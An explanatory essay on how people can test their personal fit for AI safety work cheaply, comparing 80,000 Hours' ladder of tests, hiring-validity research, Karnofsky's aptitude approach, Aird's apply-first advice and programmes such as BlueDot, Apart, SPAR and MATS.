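# Testing personal fit cheaply before committing to an AI safety career

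## Personal fit and the ladder of cheap tests

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Career advisers in and around the field tell newcomers to find out whether they suit the work through small, inexpensive trials before they take a degree, leave a job or move country. A prominent source of this advice is 80,000 Hours (2026), which gives free career guidance to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems and now ranks the risks of advanced AI first among them.

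The field needs several kinds of worker. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers technical researchers and people who work in policy, governance and operations. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds communicators to the list of people in short supply.

### What personal fit means

*How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, defines personal fit as how well someone can expect to perform in a line of work, compared with the typical person in it, if they work at it. Because the comparison is with people who already do the job, a gifted amateur may still be a below-average fit for a field full of gifted professionals. The words "if they work at it" make fit a forecast, so someone who can't program today may still be a good fit for research engineering if she learns quickly.

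A person may love reading about AI but do mediocre research on it. Her happiness in the job will still depend a great deal on how engaging she finds the hour-to-hour tasks.

Career capital consists of the skills, connections, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options. People carry it from job to job, whereas fit is specific to one person in one line of work. A senior engineer with a famous employer on her CV and two years of savings has plenty of career capital but may still be a poor fit for proving theorems about hypothetical AI systems. Good fit tends to build career capital, since people who do well at something gain a reputation and better contacts.

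80,000 Hours calculates a person's expected impact in a role by multiplying the average person's impact in that role by personal fit, meaning how well that person would perform relative to the average. Suppose the average person does 10 units of good in one role and 6 in another. Someone who would be half as effective as average in the first role would do 5 units of good there, but if they would be one and a half times as effective as average in the second, they would do 9. The organisation therefore advises people never to take a high-impact job they would be bad at.

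### Why think of it as something to test

The argument starts from unequal performance. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in a range of fields in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%.

Figures like these need some care. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of the research done with Max Daniel of the funder Coefficient Giving, found that the spread in productivity depends heavily on the kind of work. In a sample of start-ups from the programme Y Combinator, about 1% of founders held 80% of the equity. In many regular jobs, the top tenth of workers produced only about a quarter of the output.

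Talent doesn't explain all of this inequality. *How much does performance differ between people* reports that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author in the group. A commenter on the piece pointed out that bestseller lists are a winner-takes-most market, so an author with slightly more talent and slightly better marketing can end up with most of the rewards. Luck can also make outcomes unequal. Lottery winnings are wildly unequal, and nobody could have picked the winners beforehand.

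Differences in output matter to someone choosing a career only to the extent that she could have predicted them. The review's clearest evidence of such prediction comes from science, where high-school scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. 80,000 Hours estimates that in work of that sort, going from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output. So the premise looks fairly sound for research. It is weaker for operations, if operations jobs resemble the regular jobs in the review, and a would-be operations manager then has less to gain from a long search for the perfect match.

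80,000 Hours thinks introspection is a bad way to find one's fit. Intuition works well where people have had practice. A chess grandmaster has played many similar games and seen how they ended, but someone choosing a career makes a couple of big decisions in a lifetime, waits years for the results, and meets a different job market each time. People also picture the wrong parts of a job, such as a professor's tweed jacket rather than the grant applications.

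*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) provides more direct evidence. It pooled 22 meta-analyses comparing people's ratings of their own ability with their actual performance. The average correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The six meta-analyses of vocational skills found correlations from 0.19 to 0.36. Self-ratings are therefore a poor guide to performance, though the correlation is well above zero, and whether they are worse than the alternative depends on how well the alternative predicts performance.

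### What the hiring studies can support

80,000 Hours instead recommends behaving like a scientist and trying the work. It bases this advice on research into how employers select staff. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report predictive validities that they first published in 2022. A predictive validity is the correlation between a test result and job performance.

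The team corrected an old mistake. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff's scores vary less and the correlation between scores and performance shrinks, so researchers adjust it upwards. Earlier reviewers took the size of that adjustment from studies of job applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, where the reduction in variation is usually slight. The team also had newer data for some predictors. Its estimates are lower on average than those in a much-cited 1998 review. For work samples (short graded tasks that imitate the job), it estimates a correlation of 0.33 with performance, compared with 0.54 in the older review.

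| Predictor | Average validity | Low end of the 80% range | Chance of above-average performance for a person one standard deviation above average on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 68% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 64% |
| Interest match | 0.24 | −0.08 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 58% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 53% |

The first two columns of numbers come from Sackett and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from the averages. If test scores and job performance are each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.33, then a person who scores 1 on the work sample has an expected performance of 0.33. Her actual performance varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.33²), or about 0.94. The chance that it is above 0 is the chance that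 a standard normal variable falls below 0.33 / 0.94 ≈ 0.35, which is about 64%.

Without a test, the chance of performing above average would be 50%. A clearly good result on one of the better tests raises it by 14 percentage points, to 64%, so more than a third of the people who get that result will still perform below average. 80,000 Hours concludes that nobody should rule out a promising career after one or two early failures.

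The 0.33 for work samples is only slightly higher than the 0.29 for people's ratings of themselves, and the two figures may not rest on the same statistical corrections, so even the size of the gap is doubtful. These averages alone don't show that a work sample is much better than an honest self-assessment. The advice still holds because Zell and Krizan also found that self-ratings were more accurate when they concerned a specific skill, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored. Research is complex, and a newcomer has never done it, so her self-rating should be less accurate than 0.29 suggests. A few weeks of trying the work should improve that self-rating as well as producing a result.

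There are bigger problems with basing the advice on these data. Employers use tests to predict which of several applicants will do one job best. A test that does this well can still be useless to someone choosing a career, who wants to know which of several jobs she will do best. If a high score mostly reflects general ability, it suggests better prospects in every job and doesn't change how the jobs rank for her.

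The people in most of the studies already had the job, and Sackett and colleagues note that work samples don't generally suit entry-level hiring where people learn the skills after they start. A beginner's first attempt mostly measures present ability. 80,000 Hours partly addresses this by suggesting that people watch how fast they improve compared with others of similar experience. However, it also points out that applicants have already selected themselves for being a reasonable match, which lowers the correlations, so the same tests might separate people better across the whole population.

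The interview is the weakest step. 80,000 Hours suggests asking people in the field which traits drive success and how one measures up, because structured interviews come top of the table. But a structured interviewer fixes the traits in advance and rates each answer, which a friendly researcher doesn't do over coffee. That conversation seems much closer to an unstructured interview (0.19), and the researcher may be too polite to discourage her. A person can close some of the gap by putting the same prepared questions to everyone she meets, describing specific things she has done, and asking for a rating. 80,000 Hours recommends averaging five or more such opinions.

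Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than perfecting one. When Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors, including structured interviews and biographical data, the validity rose to 0.61. At that validity, the calculation above gives 78%, compared with 64% for a work sample alone. Someone choosing a career can't reproduce that combination at home, but the result is still a decent reason to collect several kinds of evidence, which is roughly what the ladder does.

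### The ladder

80,000 Hours describes a four-step cycle. First, a person makes a best-guess ranking of her options by fit, even if she has little confidence in it. Second, she lists her key uncertainties, the few questions whose answers would most change the ranking. Third, she tests these with as little time and effort as she can. Fourth, she updates the ranking. She repeats the cycle until her best guess stops changing or she has used up the time she set aside.

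A cheap test, in this sense, is a small trial, costing hours to weeks, whose result could change which option comes first. The ladder arranges tests by price, with a fresh decision after each:

1. Read career reviews and research on the area, and ask language models what the jobs are like (2–5 hours).
2. Speak to someone who works in it (2 hours).
3. Speak to a friend, for an outside view of which option is best (2 hours).
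4. Speak to three more people in the area and read one or two books (20 hours).
5. Do a relevant project, such as a side project, volunteering or a round of job applications (1–4 weeks).
6. Only then take on a work placement, an internship or graduate study (2–24 months).

The first four rungs take less than 30 hours in total. 80,000 Hours often meets people who try out economics by applying straight for a master's degree, when they could have started with a textbook.

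Letting a test result change the ranking is in some tension with the warning not to give up after an early failure, because that warning treats the tests as weak evidence. But weak evidence can still justify reversing the order of two options if they were nearly level to begin with. The ranking comes first because without it, nobody can tell which results would matter.

### A software engineer on the ladder

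A hypothetical software engineer at a bank is considering technical AI safety research. She ranks a job on a research team first, a job managing other people's research second, and staying at the bank third.

On the first rung, she reads 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* and learns that her top option includes two roles, research lead and contributor. Research leads propose projects and set direction, and the vast majority of them have a PhD, which takes four to six years. Contributors carry out the research, and a strong software engineer can apply for some of those roles right away, even without a background in machine learning. If only the lead's job appeals to her, her first choice will take years longer to reach, and she may now rank the bank above it. If a contributor's job sounds fine, her ranking stays the same.

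She then spends two hours with a research engineer and asks what he did yesterday, hour by hour. Suppose he spent most of the day working out why an experiment had failed. If that is the kind of work she most wants to escape in her current job, research management moves to the top of her list.

On the third rung, she asks a friend who is a former colleague when he has seen her at her best. He might say that she let her solo projects drift while half the office came to her for help with theirs. That too would favour management, which is a realistic alternative. 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says a good research manager often needn't be a great researcher.

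For the fourth rung, she finds three more people, at least one of whom has hired contributors, and asks each of them what separates good contributors from middling ones and where they would place her, based on this evidence. One discouraging answer should change her mind very little. If all three doubt her for the same reason, and she couldn't fix it in a few months, the research job drops to second place among her options.

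The fifth rung is the first real work sample. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably be interested in interviewing anyone who shares its interests and can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. That is too long for this rung, since four full-time weeks is about 160 hours. A hiring manager at the AI company Anthropic set a standard that fits better: being able to write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work.

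She picks a bug. If she hasn't fixed it after three weeks, and navigates the code no faster than she did in the first, she ranks management above research. If she fixes it, she has cleared a bar for an interview, which is still some way short of a job. But both bars are some years old, and 80,000 Hours now expects the field to delegate more of its work to AI and rely more on people who can oversee the output, so she would do well to ask the hiring manager on the fourth rung what he tests for today.

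She waits until now to consider something like a three-month trial position with a research team. The main result is her supervisor's judgement at the end. If he says she would need close direction for another year or two, she goes back to her second option, because the field is short of people to give that direction. She will have spent three months learning this, which could have taken years if she had begun with a PhD.

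### The case for standard quick tests

She had to design most of those tests herself, and many people wouldn't know how. Much published advice on fit suggests tests that take a lot of time or effort. For theoretical safety research, 80,000 Hours says a decent indication of fit is whether someone could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science.

One reader of the organisation's advice complained about this habit. The reader argued that students told to major in a certain subject reach the courses that would test them late in the degree, when changing direction is hard, and that the advice doesn't help people who have already left university. The reader proposed that 80,000 Hours and the community around it publish a standard set of tests for each path, starting with the easiest to try.

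Someone who admitted to being no expert on AI illustrated this with technical safety research. A newcomer would take a free online course in Python and another in algorithms, then try programming puzzles. If she enjoyed the puzzles and could solve one in about half an hour, she would go on to the next test; otherwise, she would think about other ways to contribute. The whole process might take a summer.

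The proposer recognized the main risk that a test that doesn't track the core skill will turn away good people and encourage the wrong ones. Puzzles are also duller than the subject, so a candidate may do badly just from boredom. Another participant added that employers could make a lot of money from quick, accurate tests and still don't have very good ones. However, people who test themselves, unlike job applicants, have no reason to cheat.

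Another weakness of the puzzles is that they probably come close to testing general intelligence. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of such tests at 0.31, and at only 0.23 in studies from this century. A high scorer would learn that she is likely to do somewhat better than average at many jobs, but little about which one to choose. The same research supports using tests built around a particular job, so fixing a small bug in a real machine-learning library, graded with a marking scheme, would be a better candidate. Researchers would still have to follow test-takers in their jobs for some years to learn whether the test predicted anything.

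## Testing an aptitude or applying for real work

The software engineer at the bank was testing herself for specific jobs in one field, because the ladder starts from a ranking of such jobs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, would instead have her start by testing a general skill, which she could do without leaving the bank. Michael Aird, a researcher who had given career advice to more than 200 people by 2022, would have her start by sending applications.

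### Karnofsky's aptitudes

In 2021 Karnofsky distinguished between a path and an aptitude. A path is a route to a particular role on a particular problem, such as AI governance researcher. An aptitude is a kind of skill that someone can build in many jobs and causes and later apply to several important roles. He listed nine: organisation building, politics and bureaucracy, conceptual and empirical research, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security, and academia. He conceded that the last two are close to paths.

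He prefers aptitudes mainly because people can find out how good they are at them. A small field may have only a couple of suitable vacancies in a year, and someone who gets neither learns very little about whether she would have been good at the work. But she can find out how well she manages projects at any company that has projects.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021), Karnofsky imagined two project managers. One hopes for a job at an organisation in effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The other only wants to know whether she is good at managing projects. Twenty years later, the EA organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company has a job that nobody foresaw and that takes much the same skills. The second manager's question was the useful one, and her colleagues could help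 her answer it without sharing any of her views about AI. Karnofsky thought that peers in government can tell a newcomer how she is doing after about a year.

The argument also depends on Karnofsky's view that how good someone is at her work usually matters at least as much as any difference between causes that she could predict in advance. Like the case for testing fit at all, this view is more plausible for research than for organisation building. Unfortunately, his tests are easiest to run for organisation building.

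The test there is strong performance by ordinary standards, such as raises, promotions and performance reviews. He thinks one of the best signs is that a person's closest colleagues are enthusiastic about her and would give her a glowing reference, provided that they and their employer are impressive. Early in a career, he would prioritize performing well over believing in the employer's mission. So the engineer could ask to run a project at the bank and see whether people want her to run the next one.

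Conceptual research is harder to judge, because a person working alone has no employer to grade her. Karnofsky suggested four milestones:

- She is successfully setting aside time and producing written work.
- In her own judgement, she has made several points that are new, correct and important.
- Several people whose judgement she respects, and who have thought seriously about the topic, agree.
- She is making connections that seem likely to lead to funding or a job.

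He expected many people to find the first of these hardest. The topic matters much less at the start. He told people to write about whatever they had the energy for, such as the odds of a nuclear winter this century or the flaws in an influential book, rather than start with AI governance.

These tests are slow. Karnofsky's rough guess was that an excellent fit for research would mostly reach the milestones after a year of full-time work, or after two to three years at one day a week. That time is counted from when someone sets time aside and intends to try, even if they then write nothing for two months. Communicators should also allow two to three years. Because the guess is about excellent fits, someone who misses the milestones after a year could be a decent researcher or a hopeless one.

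Slowness matters much more to someone living on savings than to someone whose employer is paying for the test, and it may matter more now than it did in 2021. In 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described scenarios to the organization that range from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A three-year test started today would end in late 2029. Even in 2021, a reader objected that fairly junior people seemed to be doing much of the most important work in AI safety. Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed in new and neglected areas with far less time, though he still expected many later opportunities to go to people who had built skills over years.

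Karnofsky suggested choosing the aptitude in which the fewest people are more in demand than you are. Taken literally, this favours small fields. An engineer better than 90% of 100,000 engineers still has 10,000 people ahead of her, while someone in the middle of a field of 200 has only 100. His informal version, to do what you'll succeed at, seems closer to what he meant. He also told people to take their own excitement seriously, since they learn faster when they follow it.

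A reader who came back to the advice after about six months thought it had probably done harm, because it gave them the idea of carrying on with life much as before, with a slight emphasis on a few aptitudes. The reader suggested working out which skills the world will need and then building those instead. People should be suspicious of a framework that recommends roughly what they were going to do anyway.

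Anyone would find it comfortable to conclude that they should carry on as before, especially after good performance reviews. The reader did accept that the safer approach is probably right for many people. Anyone who uses it can guard against drift by naming, before they start, at least one important role that the skill would help them get.

### What Karnofsky has said since

Karnofsky's later advice gives more weight to jobs in the field. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), he still thought that rushing into a mediocre fit was bad, and that it was better, if necessary, to build skills outside AI and wait for a great one. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (2024), he listed openings that had fairly clear goals and suited people who knew little about AI risk, and he asked good candidates to apply.

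Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). He now recommended listing organisations, sorting them mostly by number of openings, and looking for a job that seems exciting. He called it "insane" for people who care about the problem not to have looked. He has a financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president, and he didn't promise that everyone who looks will find a job. But his new advice fits his earlier reasoning. He had steered people away from paths partly because the jobs were so scarce, and he thinks there are now many more, with managers who can say whether the work succeeded.

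His 2021 advice on software engineering has aged less well. He suggested attending a coding bootcamp and then taking almost any engineering job, preferably among talented peers. He expected AI safety to need more engineers, and in 2024 he still called their skills especially valuable. However, Osmani (2026), in *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, describes AI agents that carry out development tasks on their own, and companies that often prefer experienced hires to new graduates. Goedecke (2026), a working engineer, writes in *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years* about feeling secure in 2021 and now doubting that the industry will survive another decade.

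AI has made the advice largely outdated for a beginner. The junior job that was supposed to give her feedback is harder to get, and failing to get one may reflect the job market more than her ability. An exercise that an AI agent can finish alone is also a poor test of an engineer. The engineer at the bank is better placed because she already has the experience, but she should test how well she directs agents and catches their mistakes.

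### Aird's case for applying first

Aird compiled *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* (2021) after calls with more than 30 people. Most of the notes cover writing, research training programmes, grants and reading. Near the end, he says that people often apply to too few things, including too few ambitious ones and too few safe ones.

A year later, this had become his main recommendation. In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael Aird and Akash (2022) advise anyone who wants to test their fit to apply for lots of real jobs, grants, degrees and internships. Aird followed this in June 2022 with a shorter list of resources, which he now considers a better starting point than the notes. In that list, he treats independent research as a backup plan because he expects most people to be happier and learn faster with a mentor.

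Aird and Akash think it is worth spending time on whether to look for jobs in AI governance or in another field, such as animal welfare, but not worth agonising over a single governance vacancy. Readers of the 2022 list also discussed working through a course curriculum alone. One who had taken the governance track of a well-known AI safety course said more than 95% of its value came from the reading.

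The first reason to apply is that starting takes little time. An initial form often takes 30 to 120 minutes. A person can easily spend longer than that reading about the employer, talking to its staff and wondering whether she would move to London for the job. Most of that effort is wasted, because employers reject most applicants and she has no decision to make until she has an offer. She can also stop after sending the form. The long work tests come later, when her chances are better and the test is more informative.

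If an applicant gets the job, she can test her fit far more thoroughly than she could alone. If she doesn't, she has still learned what the tasks are like, whether she enjoys them and how far she got. The employer may also remember her. A commenter who had helped run many hiring rounds at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had put one unsuccessful applicant in touch with a think tank, and a job there soon led to an influential one in the White House. Courses and independent projects can't lead directly to an offer, so Aird would add them only if she has time left over.

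He suggests about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about 5 for everyone else. He admits the numbers feel "pretty made up" and mostly reflect what he did himself. Filling in the initial forms for 20 applications would take 10 to 40 hours.

### Aird's own record

Aird discovered effective altruism in late 2018, while he was teaching at a school in Australia. He had done a research-focused year in psychology and published one paper. By his own account in 2020, he applied for about 30 roles in 2019 and got two offers, one in operations and one in research. In 2020 he applied for about 11 roles and got four offers, all in research.

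Both of his 2019 offers were for jobs he had not expected to suit him. One employer changed the role to fit him. He would have accepted either offer, so ruling himself out in advance would have been a mistake.

By 2020 he had worked as a researcher, published many posts and become better known, and he was applying mostly for research roles, so the jump from two offers in 30 to four in 11 doesn't show that applying made him better at getting jobs. He thinks he had the skills in 2019 but little to prove it. Employers often turned him down on his CV, but he often did fine when they let him take a work test. Also, people for whom mass applications led nowhere are less likely to write guides recommending them.

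In 2022, Aird gave a lower count of about 20 applications in 2019, with the same two offers. That would raise his success rate for the year from 7% to 10%.

### How much a rejection should change her mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that she is a good fit for a type of role. Suppose also that employers make offers to 10% of good-fit applicants and 2% of the others. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the evidence accumulates.

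A good fit gets a rejection 90% of the time, and anyone else gets one 98% of the time. After one rejection, the chance that she is a good fit is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.270 / 0.956 ≈ 28%.

For several independent rejections, 0.90 and 0.98 are each raised to the power of the number of rejections.

| Result | Chance that she is a good fit |
|---|---|
| No applications yet | 30% |
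| 1 rejection | 28% |
| 5 rejections | 22% |
| 10 rejections | 15% |
| 20 rejections | 7% |
| 19 rejections and 1 offer | 30% |

As Aird says, one rejection is almost no evidence of poor fit, but twenty are substantial evidence. Even so, about one in eight good-fit applicants would get twenty rejections in a row through bad luck. One offer offsets nineteen rejections. On the same assumptions, Aird would have about a 50% chance of being a good fit if he got two offers from 30 applications, and about 70% if he got two from 20, so the estimate depends considerably on his uncertain memory of 2019.

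The result depends heavily on the offer rates. If even good-fit applicants get offers only 4% of the time, twenty rejections lower the 30% to just 22%.

The assumption that employers' decisions are independent is the more doubtful one. If twenty employers all stop reading at the same gap in her CV, she has learned only that the gap puts employers off, which may have nothing to do with how well she would do the job. Aird's experience in 2019 looks a bit like this. She should therefore record the stage at which each employer turned her down, because five failed work tests should worry her more than fifteen rejections at the CV stage.

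### What the applications cost

A mid-career professional who broadly followed Aird's advice burnt out halfway through. They switched to volunteering, became choosier, and found a job after five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours of research, preparation, interviews and tests. That is an average of up to five hours per application, much longer than the first form takes. Rejections late in the process helped most because they were the most informative.

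Aird replied that he hadn't meant "just apply". He had told people not to deliberate for long when the first form is quick, and he thinks this advice works best alongside rules of thumb for choosing jobs. He expects that some people took it too far, but that it was a useful nudge overall. He may be right, though nobody has counted the people who gave up. Another commenter still felt shame about job rejections from more than five years earlier, and for someone like that, twenty applications in a year could be a painful way to test fit.

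Some forms are also harder than Aird's estimate implies. One applicant complained that EA employers ask enormous questions at the first stage. This applicant was probably going to skip some jobs at Aird's organisation because one question was how best to spend $10 million on the long-term future.

Applications also take up employers' time. One commenter worried that many casual applications would make it harder to spot the good ones, and thought that people who almost certainly couldn't accept a job should not apply. Aird answered that employers can reject a weak application quickly, and that marking a two-hour work test takes about ten minutes. He guessed that employers would welcome applications from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting.

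If every applicant only just met that standard, and the two chances were independent, an employer would need about 500 applicants for each great hire. Marking a test from all of them would take about 83 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a great hire, and most employers would reject many of the 500 before the test. So the time spent marking is a weak reason for an uncertain applicant not to apply, though it is a better reason for someone who already knows she would say no to an offer.

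### A three-month research trial

An application can't show what it is like to do the work for weeks. A former research manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a master's degree in literary history, found out by taking a three-month, part-time research contract on the history of social movements. She had a mentor at another organisation.

She began with her own ideas. She read a lot and kept refining her questions, but came to feel that all of them were useless. She spent about a week completely stuck. Then her mentor suggested she work on a question whose answer would help his research, and the work immediately became easier and more useful.

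She tentatively concluded that she could be an average but not a great researcher in the areas that interested her, though she thought three months was too short to be sure. In hindsight, she would have set clearer goals and pushed from the start for a question that her mentor cared about. A commenter added that skill at one kind of research doesn't predict much about skill at another, so someone who fails at solo technical work should try assisting a researcher or joining a team before giving up on research.

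Her experience is only one case, but it shows a weakness in Karnofsky's research test. A year of independent writing tests whether someone can choose her own questions and keep going alone, as well as whether she can answer them. In 2021 he thought this kind of research required that independence wherever people did it. By 2025 he was telling 80,000 Hours that people no longer need to be self-starting theorists to contribute. Someone who stalls on her own might still do well under a manager, and a trial with a mentor would show that sooner.

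### Which should come first

80,000 Hours makes a round of applications the fifth step in its series of tests, after the reading and conversations. Aird would start applying much earlier and save most of the research for the few employers that reply. In 2021, Karnofsky would have had people do ordinary work for a year or more before worrying about either, but he now tells them to look at the vacancies.

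Aird's order fits the ladder's principle of starting with the quickest test, since an application form takes an hour and the fourth rung takes 20. It works best for people whose CVs will get them as far as a work test. The engineer at the bank probably has such a CV, so she could apply for a contributor's job this week and do her reading while she waits. A recent history graduate who wants to do AI governance research may have nothing to show an employer yet. She could still send a few applications, but a short piece of research with a mentor would probably teach her more than repeated first-stage rejections.

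## What courses, hackathons, SPAR and MATS reveal about fit

The history graduate would probably find her mentor through one of AI safety's many training programmes. A programme can test whether she suits the work and teach her, so that she suits it better by the end. It can also give her a credential, since employers may trust a well-known programme or a mentor's reference more than her own account.

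A programme can be good at teaching, testing fit or improving job prospects without being good at all three. A weekend hackathon teaches very little, but it may be enough to show someone that she hates writing up experiments. A prestigious fellowship could get her interviews even if nobody there told her frankly how good she was. Someone who wants to test her fit can ask what would happen to her in the programme if she were a poor fit. If she would get the same certificate and encouraging comments, she won't learn much about her fit from either.

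Four well-known organisers cover most of the range of time commitments. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses, and Apart Research runs weekend hackathons. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs part-time mentees with researchers. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, runs full-time research fellowships.

| Programme | Time | Money | Selectivity | What it can help settle |
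|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot project sprint | 25 hours, online | Free | Favours graduates of BlueDot's technical course | Whether she likes choosing and running small experiments |
| Apart hackathon | 48 hours, online or at a local hub | Prizes for the best reports | Easy to enter, selective afterwards | Whether she can turn an idea into a finished report |
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for 3 months, remote | Unpaid | 13–33% got in (autumn 2025) | Whether she can keep a supervised project going |
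| MATS, summer 2026 | 40 hours a week for 12 weeks | $15,000 stipend, housing and meals | 5.7% got offers | How she does at full-time research with a mentor |

### BlueDot's courses and projects

BlueDot's courses take 25 to 40 hours each, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. A course can show someone whether the subject still interests her after 30 hours, and perhaps which part of the field she should look at next, but not whether she can do research.

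BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is a better test. A participant spends 25 hours extending a published paper or improving research code, then publishes a write-up. Once a week she joins about eight peers and an AI safety expert for an hour of feedback. The expert's role is to help with her project, so she may have to ask directly how her work compares with other people's. BlueDot Impact also recommends that software engineers do a project of under a week to find out which part of the field needs their skills, and thinks they will learn more from it than from months of deliberation.

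BlueDot says on its home page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months of a course. It also says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and that hundreds now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, so both claims could be true if the 25% covers only recent graduates or includes jobs that have little to do with AI. Neither claim shows how many of these people would have gotten such a job anyway.

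### Apart's hackathons

Apart describes its hackathons as a way to test fit without disrupting a career. At one event with hubs in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages. In Bogotá, 33 people showed up and 25 submitted a report, and most of them had never done AI safety research.

Judges score the hackathon reports. For a biosecurity hackathon that feeds into Apart's fellowship, the organisers set up a panel of more than 40 people to rate novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The scores are more useful to a participant than the prizes. At the 17-city event, the organisers divided the six winning places among the regions, and the only project from Da Nang in Vietnam won nothing despite scoring in the top 5% of 216 submissions. But each score is for the whole team, so a participant has to judge for herself how much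 of it she earned.

Promising teams go on to a "Studio" of four to six weeks, then a fellowship of four to six months. Most people leave earlier, which Apart Research considers an advantage. By November 2025 it counted more than 5,000 participants, 485 reports, 105 fellows and 30 job placements. That is about one report for every ten participants, so unless the teams were very large, many people never submitted one. People who quit during a hackathon learn something from it, but it may only be that they dislike hackathons.

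The 30 placements are 0.6% of participants. Apart admits it used to track people at local sites poorly, and many participants presumably weren't looking for a job, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Apart also said it couldn't support all its qualified applicants, so not being invited is weak evidence of poor fit.

### SPAR

A weekend can't show whether someone will stay with a problem once it gets boring. SPAR's spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and ran from 16 February to 16 May. At 5 to 20 hours a week, a participant would work 65 to 260 hours in total, which the engineer at the bank could do without resigning.

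In *Research program for AI risks*, SPAR promises that mentees will learn whether this path is right for them. They work on a mentor's project, get regular feedback and present the result at an online conference. Most projects lead to a paper or preprint, but a paper with several authors doesn't show what each of them did, so the mentor's opinion is better evidence. For mentees who work on the project five hours a week after their jobs, slow progress may reflect tiredness more than lack of ability.

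SPAR mentors choose their own mentees. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. People who send more applications may also be stronger candidates, so the gap may overstate how much an extra application helps. The most popular project had 249 applicants and the least popular had five, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on which projects they pick.

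One mentee credits SPAR with helping her get an AI safety job at Google. She received the offer while the programme was still running, and nobody can tell whether she would have got it without SPAR.

### MATS and its cheap first form

MATS takes much more time: 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, or 480 hours, mostly in Berkeley or London. A student with a free summer may give up very little, and MATS will pay $19,200 for summer 2027. Applications open on 17 December 2026. The engineer would probably have to leave the bank to take part.

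In return, she would meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan and present her work at a symposium. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and, as MATS explained before the summer 2026 round, a double-blind review of their work. About 80% of applicants get an extension, so getting one would be fairly weak evidence of fit, but a refusal ought to worry her.

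MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some said that even three-month fellowship projects often can't show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

Applying takes far less time. Most people finished the first form for summer 2026 in one to two hours. The current version takes a few hours and includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who advance may also have to complete a coding assessment that takes three to five hours.

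MATS (2026), a detailed analysis of the summer 2026 round, gives an unusually good view of what those hours achieve. It has no named author and is not on MATS's website. But it draws on MATS's internal records and recommends changes to the next round, so someone involved in MATS's admissions probably wrote it.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of that analysis, counts 2,203 applicants. Of these, 1,991 passed the first stage, 804 reached the third, 189 made at least one mentor's ranking, and 126 got offers. Nine in ten applicants pass the first stage, so passing it is almost no evidence of her fit. Reaching the third stage is a better sign. Language models did the scoring before the third stage, so 1,399 people probably dropped out before any mentor had looked at their work.

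### Which applicants did well

Mentors rate MATS fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS can therefore check whether its admissions tests predicted these ratings.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined a commercial coding test in three cohorts. In randomly chosen pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

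That may be right for MATS, but coding may still matter to the work. Mentors rated only people who got in, and a weak coder who got in must have impressed the reviewers in some other way, for instance with good publications. The data therefore compare strong coders with people who have other strengths. They leave out weak coders with no other strengths, and someone testing her own fit can't rule out being one.

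Using everything in the application works a little better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The two higher figures are inflated because they come from only 67 and 55 fellows and use at least seven predictors. With that many predictors and so few fellows, random noise alone would explain a tenth of the variation or more. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to score them highly on everything.

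MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared applicants' overall application scores with their scores on a five-hour take-home test that Anthropic and OpenAI mentors had designed separately. The correlation was 0.05 among 87 people. All 87 had already passed several rounds of screening, so the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants.

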